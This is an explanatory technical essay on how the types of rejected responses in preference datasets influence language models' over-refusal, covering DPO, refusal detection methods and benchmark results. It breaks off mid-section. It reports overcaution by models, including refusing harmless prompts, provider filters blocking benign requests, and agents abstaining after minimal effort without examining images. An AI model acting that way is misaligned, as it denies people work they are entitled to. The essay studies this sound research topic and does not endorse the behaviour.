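# How the distribution of rejected responses in preference data affects over-refusal

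## Preference pairs, refusals and over-refusal

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For example, the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" could have "Canberra" as the chosen response and "I don't know" as the rejected one. Developers train language models on large collections of these pairs, usually after the models have learned to follow instructions. This preference tuning shifts a model's outputs toward responses like the chosen ones and away from responses like the rejected ones.

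Preference datasets differ in their rejected responses. In one, "I don't know" may be the rejected response to thousands of answerable questions. In another, every rejected response may be a wrong or harmful answer, with no refusals among them. It is unclear how this difference affects the tuned model's refusals, particularly over-refusal, which means refusing a prompt that the model should have answered. Even the direction of the effect is disputed. Common sense suggests that a model trained against "I don't know" will produce it less often, but some claim that rejected refusals push a model toward over-refusal.

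### From a pair to a training signal

Preference tuning normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses. SFT has no rejected responses, so training on the answer "Canberra" raises that answer's probability but doesn't mark "I don't know" as worse than any other text the model might have produced. A preference pair can do so by including "I don't know" as the rejected response.

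Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method (DPO) that trains on the pairs directly. It needs two copies of the model. One copy changes during training. The other, the reference model, stays frozen and serves as the baseline for measuring change; it is usually the model as SFT left it. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

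Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ after prompt $x$, and the reference model gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is how many times more probable the response has become since training began. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

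At the start of training the two copies are identical, both ratios equal 1, and the loss on the Australia pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of "I don't know". With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. It falls to the same value if the probability of "Canberra" doesn't change and that of "I don't know" drops to a quarter of what it was. The loss depends only on the size of one ratio relative to the other, so we can't tell from a low loss which response's probability changed. The gradient is more informative about this.

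Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that learns to score the chosen response above the rejected one. The language model then trains to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### Safety refusals and abstentions

A refusal is any response that declines to answer. A safety refusal declines because the request seems harmful. An abstention declines because the model lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer, and typically reads "I don't know". Terms vary in the literature. For example, *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for every refusal and sorts the grounds into the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The narrower sense is more useful for studying over-refusal, because safety refusals and abstentions are wrongful for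 different reasons.

A safety refusal is an over-refusal if the request was harmless. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, give the example of a request to analyse the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?". The sentence is alarming but the task is harmless, so a model that declines it has over-refused. Declining to write a guide for hacking into a government database is correct. People may disagree about whether a borderline prompt is harmless, but the answer does not depend on which model receives it.

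Whether an abstention counts as over-refusal depends on what the model knows. "I don't know" is the right reply to a question about an obscure date if a small model never learned it, but the same reply is over-refusal if a larger model would have answered correctly. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) uses this distinction in its "over-conservativeness score", which counts the questions that a model could answer correctly before training but refuses afterwards. This is the strictest definition, and it requires knowing what the model could answer before training. Many benchmarks use a simpler test and treat a question as answerable if the answer key has an answer to it.

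Reducing false statements can lead to this sort of over-refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues. On one factual task, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rate of invented answers among the questions it attempted, but it falsely refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. In the paper's own experiment with 599 participants, people were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they recognised the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. The participants rated single responses and did not label training pairs, but if raters who do label pairs have similar preferences, refusals will tend to end up as the rejected responses even if no developer planned it.

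### Recall, precision and the over-refusal rate

The over-refusal rate is the number of wrongful refusals divided by the number of prompts the model should have answered. Abstention recall and abstention precision are also common measures. Recall is the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained, and precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were correct.

Suppose a model faces ten questions. It should answer six and abstain on four.

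| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer (6) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Should abstain (4) | – | 0 | 4 |

Recall is 4 out of 4, or 100%, and precision is 4 out of 7, or 57%. The model declined 3 of the 6 questions it should have answered, an over-refusal rate of 50%. Recall does not measure over-refusal, so a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would also have 100% recall.

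Precision reveals the problem here, but it depends on the mix of questions. If the same six questions are combined with 97 that call for abstention, and the model abstains on all 97, precision rises to 97% while the over-refusal rate stays at 50%. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets and concentrated on recall because precision was generally high, but high precision alone does not show that a model rarely over-refuses. The formulas also vary. Wen and colleagues include wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator of one version of recall, which would give the model above a score of 80%.

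The measures can give conflicting results for the same model. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an explicit option to abstain. The correct answer was among the options in one condition and replaced by a wrong one in the other. When the correct answer was available, abstention ranged from 0.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 63.0% for its GPT-6 Astra. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. Astra also had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, even though it abstained most often when the correct answer was available. Its 63.0% is not strictly an over-refusal rate, because Astra may have been unable to identify the correct option.

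In *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark for agents that read satellite imagery, three OpenAI models, including Astra, abstained in 29.7% to 42.9% of runs on recognition questions, where abstaining counts as an error. They abstained after a median of two or three tool calls, mostly without opening an image, compared with five to ten calls when they answered. On questions that needed a map, they were right in 85.4% to 98.0% of the runs they answered. The questions they declined may have been harder, but low effort seems to be at least part of the reason they abstained.

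Abstention rates also depend on the format of the test. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), mean abstention in a set of open models rose from 20% to 91% when a line added to the prompt named an abstention reply and restricted the answer format. Under that format, raising the threshold in the stated scoring rule from 0.5 to 0.9 changed mean abstention by less than one point. It is therefore reasonable to compare a model's rates before and after preference tuning on one fixed test, but mostly not to compare rates across tests.

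### Safety over-refusal in 2026

Tests of safety over-refusal use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, the first benchmark dedicated to the problem, has 250 hand-written safe prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench expanded the approach to 80,000 synthetic prompts, and later suites such as FalseReject use prompts selected more deliberately to trigger refusals.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, September 2026) is about persuasion, but an appendix reports a screen of ten public prompt suites. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts once each to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models, neither from the tested model's developer, both labelled it as one. For four suites of harmless prompts, the table gives the percentage of prompts that led to a refusal written by the model itself, with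 the number of prompts in each suite in brackets.

| Model | XSTest (250) | OKTest (300) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | FalseReject (1,187) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 0.3 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 1.0 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

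The six models refuse so few prompts in the older suites that these suites barely distinguish them. On XSTest, a rate of 0.4% is one prompt out of 250, and the models differ by at most six prompts. They still differ widely on OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject. Jordan took the "harmless" labels from the suites, so some of the refusals on FalseReject may concern prompts that a careful reader would also hesitate over. Even so, if a model already scores near zero on XSTest, finding no change on that suite alone is weak evidence that its over-refusal is unchanged.

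The same models refused between 59.7% and 98.4% of prompts in the harmful suites. A low over-refusal rate is informative only alongside the refusal rate on harmful prompts, because a model that never refuses has an over-refusal rate of zero.

### Errors in detecting a refusal

To calculate any of these rates, a person or program must decide whether each reply is a refusal. The simplest method is string matching, which looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In Jordan's screen, string matching overestimated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate, at 32.8% compared with the judges' 20.9%, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It underestimated Opus 5's rate, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 declines in conversational language.

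Comparisons with human labels show that string matching misses refusals, but they differ on how many. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared it with two annotators on 200 responses from 32 models. When it flagged a refusal it was right 93.0% of the time, but it missed 41 of 94 refusals. String matching did better on responses to XSTest, where *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found 90.0% agreement with human labels, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a trained classifier. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends string matching for measuring over-refusal, citing an earlier human validation on XSTest, and reports that LlamaGuard-3, a classifier built to detect harm, usually gave lower over-refusal figures for fine-tuned models. The studies probably disagree because they tested different populations of models. String matching works well when refusals follow a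 template and poorly otherwise.

String matching can mismeasure the effect of preference tuning on refusals. If the rejected refusals in a dataset all open with the same apology, training may teach the model to drop the apology and decline in other words, and string matching would record a fall in refusals that did not happen. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports that, in one setting, a model whose sampling the experimenters had altered refused 53.5% of unsafe prompts according to string matching on its openings and 97.5% according to WildGuard.

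Judge models also make errors. In a human check of 100 responses, which deliberately over-sampled difficult cases, Jordan found that the human agreed with the judges on 91.0% of the responses where the two judges agreed with each other. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges had marked the reply as declined and the human had read it as compliance, so the FalseReject figures may be a little high.

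### Refusals that the model did not write

Some refusals come from separate classifiers that providers run, which can stop a request before or during generation. To a user, these look like any other refusal. In Jordan's screen, the provider's classifier blocked 794 of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and 517 of those were labeled harmless. Opus 5 itself wrote 790 refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier stopped 17.4% of prompts and the model declined a further 6.2%, so the classifier caused nearly three quarters of the over-refusals that a naive count would attribute to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 classifier blocks, while Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none.

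Other measurements from 2026 are consistent with this. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on prompts about protein design and found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code. They attribute the provider's high refusal rate more to the access path than to the model's weights. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 provider refusals, all from four Claude models. The stated reason for 99.40% of them was a restriction on cyber content. In the decision experiments of *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a safety filter on Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls on one task when a gamble was listed first and 1% when the safe option was listed first.

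Preference data can explain only the refusals that the model writes itself. A commercial model's overall refusal rate can also include requests blocked by the provider's filter, so it is weak evidence about the model's preference pairs until those blocks are subtracted. Outsiders can subtract them only if the provider's interface reports them separately. Researchers avoid this problem when they run open-weight models on their own machines, without a provider's filter.

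## What the distribution of rejected responses is and how to measure it

The rejected-response distribution of a preference dataset is how often each type of response is the rejected one, for each class of prompt. Measuring it means sorting the prompts into those the model should answer and those it should refuse, sorting the responses by type, and counting. If $N(c,w,l)$ is the number of pairs in which a prompt of class $c$ has a chosen response of type $w$ and a rejected response of type $l$, then the share of type $l$ among the rejected responses to that class is

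$$q(l\mid c)=\frac{\sum_{w}N(c,w,l)}{\sum_{w,\,l'}N(c,w,l')}$$

The sum over $w$ discards the type of the chosen response, so a refusal that lost to a correct answer counts the same as one that lost to another refusal. The full table of counts lists these two cases separately. It has eight rows when the only types of response are answers and refusals.

| The model should | Chosen | Rejected | What the label favours |
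|---|---|---|---|
| answer | answer | refusal | answering |
| answer | answer | answer | a better answer |
| answer | refusal | answer | over-refusal |
| answer | refusal | refusal | a better-worded over-refusal |
| refuse | refusal | answer | refusing |
| refuse | refusal | refusal | a better-worded refusal |
| refuse | answer | refusal | answering what it should refuse |
| refuse | answer | answer | a less bad answer |

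The rejected response is a refusal in four of the eight rows, and in only one of those is the chosen response an answer to a prompt that the model should answer. A finer table would separate wrong answers from harmful ones, and abstentions from safety refusals. This is easy for some question-answering datasets, because their creators write each rejected response to contain a known type of error. Most datasets have no record of the types, so someone has to infer them afterwards.

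For abstentions, a prompt's class depends on what the model being trained knows, so the same preference pair can favour a correct answer in one model and a guess in another.

### Two datasets with 300 rejected refusals each

Suppose two datasets have 1,000 pairs each. In both, 700 pairs set a correct answer against a wrong one, and the rejected response in the other 300 is a refusal. In dataset A, each of these refusals is an "I don't know" reply to a question the model could answer, and it loses to the correct answer. In dataset B, each is a curt refusal of a harmful request, and it loses to a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. Raters could easily produce dataset B, since *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that earlier user studies found people generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives to bare ones.

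| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected refusals, all prompts | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Rejected refusals, prompts the model should answer | 300 of 1,000 | 0 of 700 |
| Rejected refusals, prompts the model should refuse | – | 300 of 300 |
| Refusals that lost to an answer | 300 | 0 |
| Chosen refusals | 0 | 300 |

"30% of the rejected responses are refusals" is true of both datasets. But dataset A has 300 comparisons between refusing and answering, all of which answering wins, and dataset B has none. A model could satisfy every label in dataset B by changing how it declines, without changing how often. (Training on those pairs might still change how often it declines, since DPO acts on the probabilities of particular strings of words.)

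In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) use the term "measurable preferences" for the ways in which the two responses in a dataset's pairs differ. If both responses refuse, or neither does, even a careful rater can't express a preference about refusing. The only preference about refusals that dataset B can measure is about their wording.

### Chosen refusals, quality and authorship

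The share of refusals among chosen responses is separate from the share among rejected ones. Adding 300 pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer would give dataset A 300 more chosen refusals, but it would still have 300 rejected ones. Some explanations of over-refusal concern only chosen responses, so an audit should count refusals in both groups.

The quality rank of the rejected response is also different from its type. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contentious topics, annotators ranked responses from four models at each turn, and either a refusal or a badly wrong answer could have come last. Rank measures how much the raters disliked a response, but not why. It does affect the table indirectly, because Movva and colleagues paired only the top response with the bottom one, and pairing the middle responses as well could give a different mix of types.

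Knowing which model wrote a response helps a little more, because models refuse in different styles. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason, compared with 23% across all the models it tested. If GPT-4o wrote the rejected responses, any refusals among them are probably short and formulaic, but we still wouldn't know how many there are.

The way dataset creators sample responses can matter as much as the models they use. Annotators for PRISM and for Community Alignment, another preference dataset, had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models sampled at high temperature, which makes output more varied. Movva and colleagues found that these responses often differed in whether they engaged with the prompt at all. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted to give four responses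 with diverse values, and they differed mainly in content.

Dataset creators often report the quality and authorship of rejected responses but not their type. For example, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka et al., 2026) describes an Arabic–English dataset that seven scholars built over about a year to align models with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. The scholars compared responses from three models and marked each response great, acceptable or unacceptable. Unacceptable responses became the rejected side of a pair, usually with an expert-written response as the chosen side.

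This dataset has 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts, with 2,357 distinct chosen responses and 5,329 distinct rejected ones. Experts wrote the chosen response in 91.0% of the pairs, and models wrote all the rejected ones. The dataset's statistics don't include how many rejected responses were refusals, how many were factually wrong and how many conflicted with the framework. The framework permits a response to refrain from prescribing one course of action where the tradition leaves room for choice, so a rejected response might have been too evasive or too definite, and pairs of those two kinds favour opposite behaviour. Sencar and colleagues found that experts in blind comparisons preferred the model trained with the preference pairs in 28.0% of judgments and the model trained without them in 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without those counts, a reader can't tell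 whether a different mix of rejected responses might have had a larger effect.

The people who marked the responses had already read each one, so recording a type for each rejected response would have taken little extra work. For existing datasets, the types have to come from automatic labelling.

### String matching

String matching is easy to run on preference data, as it is on test results, but it misses refusals that lack a stock phrase. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on refusals with the formulaic opening removed, leaving only the explanation. When they asked the model how to blow up a house, it replied that this is illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help. It never said that it couldn't or wouldn't assist, so a search for "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" would count the reply as an answer.

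The method also picks up responses that aren't refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, searched nearly 50,000 pairs for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model" and flagged about 6,700. Pasch then hand-labelled both responses in 1,750 of the flagged pairs. Of these 3,500 responses, 34.8% were refusals, 24.6% were disclaimers, which mention a limitation or concern and then attempt the task, and 40.6% were ordinary answers. Many of the ordinary answers were probably the unflagged response in a flagged pair, so the percentages don't measure the search's precision.

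Errors in string matching are a particular problem in preference data if they are more common among chosen responses than rejected ones, or vice versa. Pasch found that safety refusals were preferred more often when they were longer. If the longer ones also use fewer stock phrases, string matching will miss a larger share of the chosen refusals than of the rejected ones, and refusals will seem to be rejected more often than they are.

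A text pattern may work well on one dataset and poorly on another, just as it may with replies from different models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used text patterns to study constructions such as "X, not Y". When people checked 20 matches per corpus, the pattern for that construction was right 35% of the time in papers from 2019 and 75% of the time in papers from 2026. The samples are small and the subject isn't refusals, but the accuracy of a pattern such as "I cannot" could also vary between datasets. An auditor who compares two preference datasets should hand-check some matches from each.

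### Judge models and trained classifiers

A judge model can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it needs a definition of refusal, and researchers define it differently. The labelling prompt in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts only explicit declines, so a lecture or a safer alternative doesn't count unless the model also explicitly declines. The prompt in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, on which deflections and non-answers score 0, the same as outright refusals. Kim and Kim's reply about the house would not be a refusal under the first definition and would probably score close to 0 under the second. An audit based on a judge model is therefore hard to interpret unless the prompt is published.

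LLM judges agree fairly well with human labels. On Pasch's 3,500 responses, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Pasch checked 50 of the disagreements and found the human label correct in 49. Kim and Kim report a kappa of 0.81 for a judge that separated real compliance from partial or overcautious replies. Judges also sometimes refuse to label a response, as happened with 0.5% of the responses in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, presumably those with the most harmful content.

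For the full dataset, Pasch trained a smaller classifier on the hand labels. It reached 88% accuracy on held-out examples, but those came from the pre-filtered sample, in which about a third of responses were refusals. In the full dataset fewer than 6% are, so even rare mistakes on ordinary answers could make up a sizable share of the responses it labeled as refusals. If it mistook 1% of the roughly 87,000 ordinary answers for refusals, about 870 of the 5,857 refusals it found would actually be ordinary answers. Ordinary answers win far more often than refusals, so these mistakes would inflate the measured win rate of refusals.

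### Probability under the reference model

DPO already calculates how probable each rejected response is under the reference model, so this measurement requires no extra computation. It can distinguish a dataset full of refusals that the model rarely produces from one full of refusals that it often produces, even if a judge labels them identically.

You can't tell what type of response you have from its probability, because a wrong answer and a refusal can be equally probable. Long responses also have lower probabilities than short ones, because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a curt refusal will usually seem more "typical" than a careful explanation. Averaging over the words reduces this problem but favours formulaic text.

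The probability of one specific refusal can also be much lower than the total probability of refusing. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 40% of the time, spread evenly over 200 wordings. Each wording has a probability of only 0.2%, so an auditor who checked just one would conclude that the model almost never refuses. To estimate the real rate, the auditor has to sample many responses and label them, which again requires a judge. The results also apply only to that reference model.

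### Learned features

All of these methods require the auditor to decide in advance to look for refusals. Movva and colleagues instead learn the types from the data. They turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with a few active features, then learns 32 features of these differences, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model writes a description of each feature, such as "refuses user's request", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. Another model checks the description on 300 held-out pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

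The method can find preferences that nobody thought to look for, but it can't fill in the prompt-by-response table by itself. It works from the responses without the prompt, so it doesn't sort refusals by whether the model should have answered. It also takes the difference between the two responses, so when both refuse, most of what makes them refusals should cancel, and the 300 refusal pairs in dataset B would show up as a preference for explanations.

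The descriptions are also approximate. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' responses to their prompt, the refusal feature was active in 16% of pairs, but a judge model that Movva and colleagues asked to identify explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. The features also account for preferences much better on Arena than on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They achieved 93% of the improvement over chance of a reward model trained on the same data on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Because the analysis filtered out most questions with an objectively correct answer, it provides little evidence about abstentions on factual questions.

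### How refusals fare in real comparisons

Chatbot Arena users vote against refusals by a wide margin. Pasch's study of 49,938 single-turn pairs separates safety refusals, which Pasch calls "ethical", from "technical" ones. Technical refusals cite missing information or abilities, so they include most abstentions. In a follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), two judge models compared the same pairs. The table gives the percentage of wins, losses and ties.

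| Response (number) | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer (87,054) | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Safety refusal (2,655) | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal (3,202) | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

These rates include pairs in which both models refused. Users chose a safety refusal over an ordinary answer 4% of the time and a technical refusal over an ordinary answer 13% of the time.

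The judge models rated safety refusals much more favourably than users did. Pasch suggests that the judges' own safety training leads them to treat refusals as good behaviour, but the study doesn't test this. Safety refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o as with users (50% compared with 51%), but GPT-4o mostly turned ties into wins. Since a tie doesn't produce a preference pair, replacing the users with GPT-4o would leave the number of rejected safety refusals almost unchanged and nearly quadruple the number of chosen ones. Excluding ties, safety refusals lost 86% of comparisons with users as judges, 62% with GPT-4o and 68% with Llama 3 70B. Technical refusals lost between 69% and 74% with all three.

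Who labels a dataset may therefore affect the balance of safety refusals more than the balance of abstentions. Zamaraeva and colleagues note that two widely used open datasets, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, rely on roughly GPT-4-class models as judges, whereas HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use human raters. Other things being equal, I would expect more chosen safety refusals in the first two, but datasets usually differ in other ways, and newer judges may behave differently.

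To place these losses in the table, we also need to know which prompts the models refused. Pasch ran the prompts behind the safety refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged 796 and did not flag 1,859. Users chose the refusal 11% of the time and rejected it 43% of the time on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on unflagged ones. About three quarters of the rejected safety refusals were therefore responses to unflagged prompts, which often involved jokes or cheating in video games. If those prompts were harmless, most of the rejected safety refusals were over-refusals.

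Movva and colleagues also found that Arena users dislike refusals. Refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. But when they read the pairs in which the feature was strongest, they mostly saw correct refusals of toxic requests losing to unsafe responses. The two accounts are compatible, because the strongest examples aren't a random sample, a moderation filter lets some harmful prompts through, and the studies used different releases of the Arena data. Both kinds of loss clearly occur, but their proportions are uncertain. The mix of prompts may itself depend on refusals, since refusals can affect whether users make risky requests at all (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025, *User preferences for large language model refusals*).

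Refusals' losses on harmful requests affect reward models trained on the data. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena data, and it scored 8.9% on the safety portion of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. After they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other areas. Each swap turns a rejected refusal into a chosen one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer rejected refusals from the effect of having more chosen ones. They also don't report an over-refusal rate.

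Other datasets show different preferences. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points, and so did expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly. Those raters favoured safety refusals of harmful requests and disliked evasive replies elsewhere, so a single figure that counted both as "refusals" would have hidden both preferences. In PRISM, declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic also lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often combine preference datasets, and in a mixture of Arena and HH-RLHF, refusing a harmful request would lose in some pairs and win in others.

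## What training on a rejected refusal does to the model

Chatbot Arena users vote against refusals far more often than for them, so a preference dataset made from their votes will contain many rejected refusals. DPO treats these like any other rejected response. It makes a small change to the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is opposite to the gradient.

### The gradient for one pair

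Let $u=\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)$, which measures how much more the chosen response has gained since training began than the rejected one. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta u)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)$. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they disappear when we differentiate $u$. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\;\sigma(-\beta u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

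Because training moves against the gradient, the first term in the brackets pushes the probability of the chosen response up, and the second pushes that of the rejected response down. If the chosen response is "Canberra" and the rejected one is "I don't know", this pushes the model toward answering.

The factor $\sigma(-\beta u)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it is larger the more wrongly the model orders the pair, with the reference model as the baseline. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. If training doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of "I don't know", with $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight drops only to 0.47. It doesn't reach 0.1 until $u$ is about 22, when the odds of "Canberra" against "I don't know" have grown by a factor of more than three billion. Margins that large are possible for long responses, because the log probability of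 a response is a sum over its words. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, training could make the model's output degenerate.

### Four possible responses

Suppose a model has only four possible responses to a question: the correct answer, a wrong answer, "I don't know", and a refusal in other words. The model gives each response a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. (Real models do this one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.)

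The gradient of $\log\pi(y)$ with respect to each response's logit is 1 for $y$ and 0 for the others, minus that response's current probability. The subtracted probabilities are the same whether $y$ is the chosen or the rejected response, so they cancel when DPO takes the difference between the two gradients. A DPO step therefore raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected logit by the same amount, and leaves the other two unchanged. The table shows the probabilities before and after changing some of the logits by 1.

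| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Reworded refusal | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Correct answer up, "I don't know" down | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Only "I don't know" down | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Only the wrong answer down | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The full DPO step cuts refusals by more than half. The reworded refusal also becomes less likely, even though it isn't in the pair, because raising the probability of the correct answer lowers the probability of everything else.

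If only the logit of "I don't know" falls, the probabilities of the reworded refusal and the wrong answer both rise. Total refusal still falls, because the probability of "I don't know" drops by about 0.18 and only 0.04 of that goes to the reworded refusal. This holds for any starting probabilities as long as the other logits stay fixed, since only part of the probability lost from one refusal can go to another. When the model does answer, it is still correct 60% of the time, as it was before the change.

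If the wrong answer is rejected instead and only its logit falls, total refusal rises from 0.50 to 0.57, because most of the lost probability goes to refusals. If the correct answer's logit also rises by 1, total refusal falls to 0.36. So in this example, rejecting a wrong answer can raise refusal if the push toward the correct answer is weak, but rejecting a refusal can't.

### How rejected refusals could raise over-refusal

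A rejected refusal can raise over-refusal in a real model only if one of the example's assumptions fails. The logits might not move independently, so that lowering a refusal's logit also lowers the answers' logits. Or the chosen response might itself be a refusal, so that the pair doesn't favour answering.

A weaker version of the argument is that the training signal fades while the model is still more likely to refuse than to answer. This could leave over-refusal high but couldn't raise it. Someone who tested only the finished model might still think the rejected refusals had raised it.

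A narrow search of arXiv in October 2026 found no study reporting that rejected refusals had raised over-refusal, though one may exist. The three possibilities can still be checked against experiments on related questions.

### Shared parameters

A real model doesn't have a separate logit for each response that training can adjust on its own. The same parameters produce every response to every prompt, so a step on one pair also changes the model's responses to other prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce over-refusal, uses an approximation for how a small training step on prompt $x$ changes the model's predictions on another prompt $x'$:

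$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training prompt. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much the logits for the two prompts depend on the same parameters, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits to changes in log probabilities. If $\mathcal{K}$ is near zero, training on one prompt has almost no effect on the other.

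In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) calculated gradients for Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. The gradient for refusing the harmful prompts was more similar to the gradient for refusing the harmless look-alikes than to the gradient for helping with them. Training the model to refuse harmful prompts can therefore make it more likely to refuse the look-alikes, even when the training data contain correct, helpful responses to them.

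Chen and colleagues studied SFT, where the model was trained to imitate the refusals. A rejected refusal has the opposite sign in the gradient. If the same similarity holds during preference training, making refusals less likely on one set of prompts should also make them less likely on similar prompts. This would reduce over-refusal, but it could also reduce correct refusals of harmful requests. The approximation only covers small steps and leaves out the chosen response, so a full training run could have a different effect.

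### Likelihood displacement

The more serious concern about shared parameters is that the chosen answer may lose probability along with the rejected refusal. The loss depends only on the gap between them, so the loss can fall while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). When both lose probability, responses outside the pair must gain it, and those could include other refusals.

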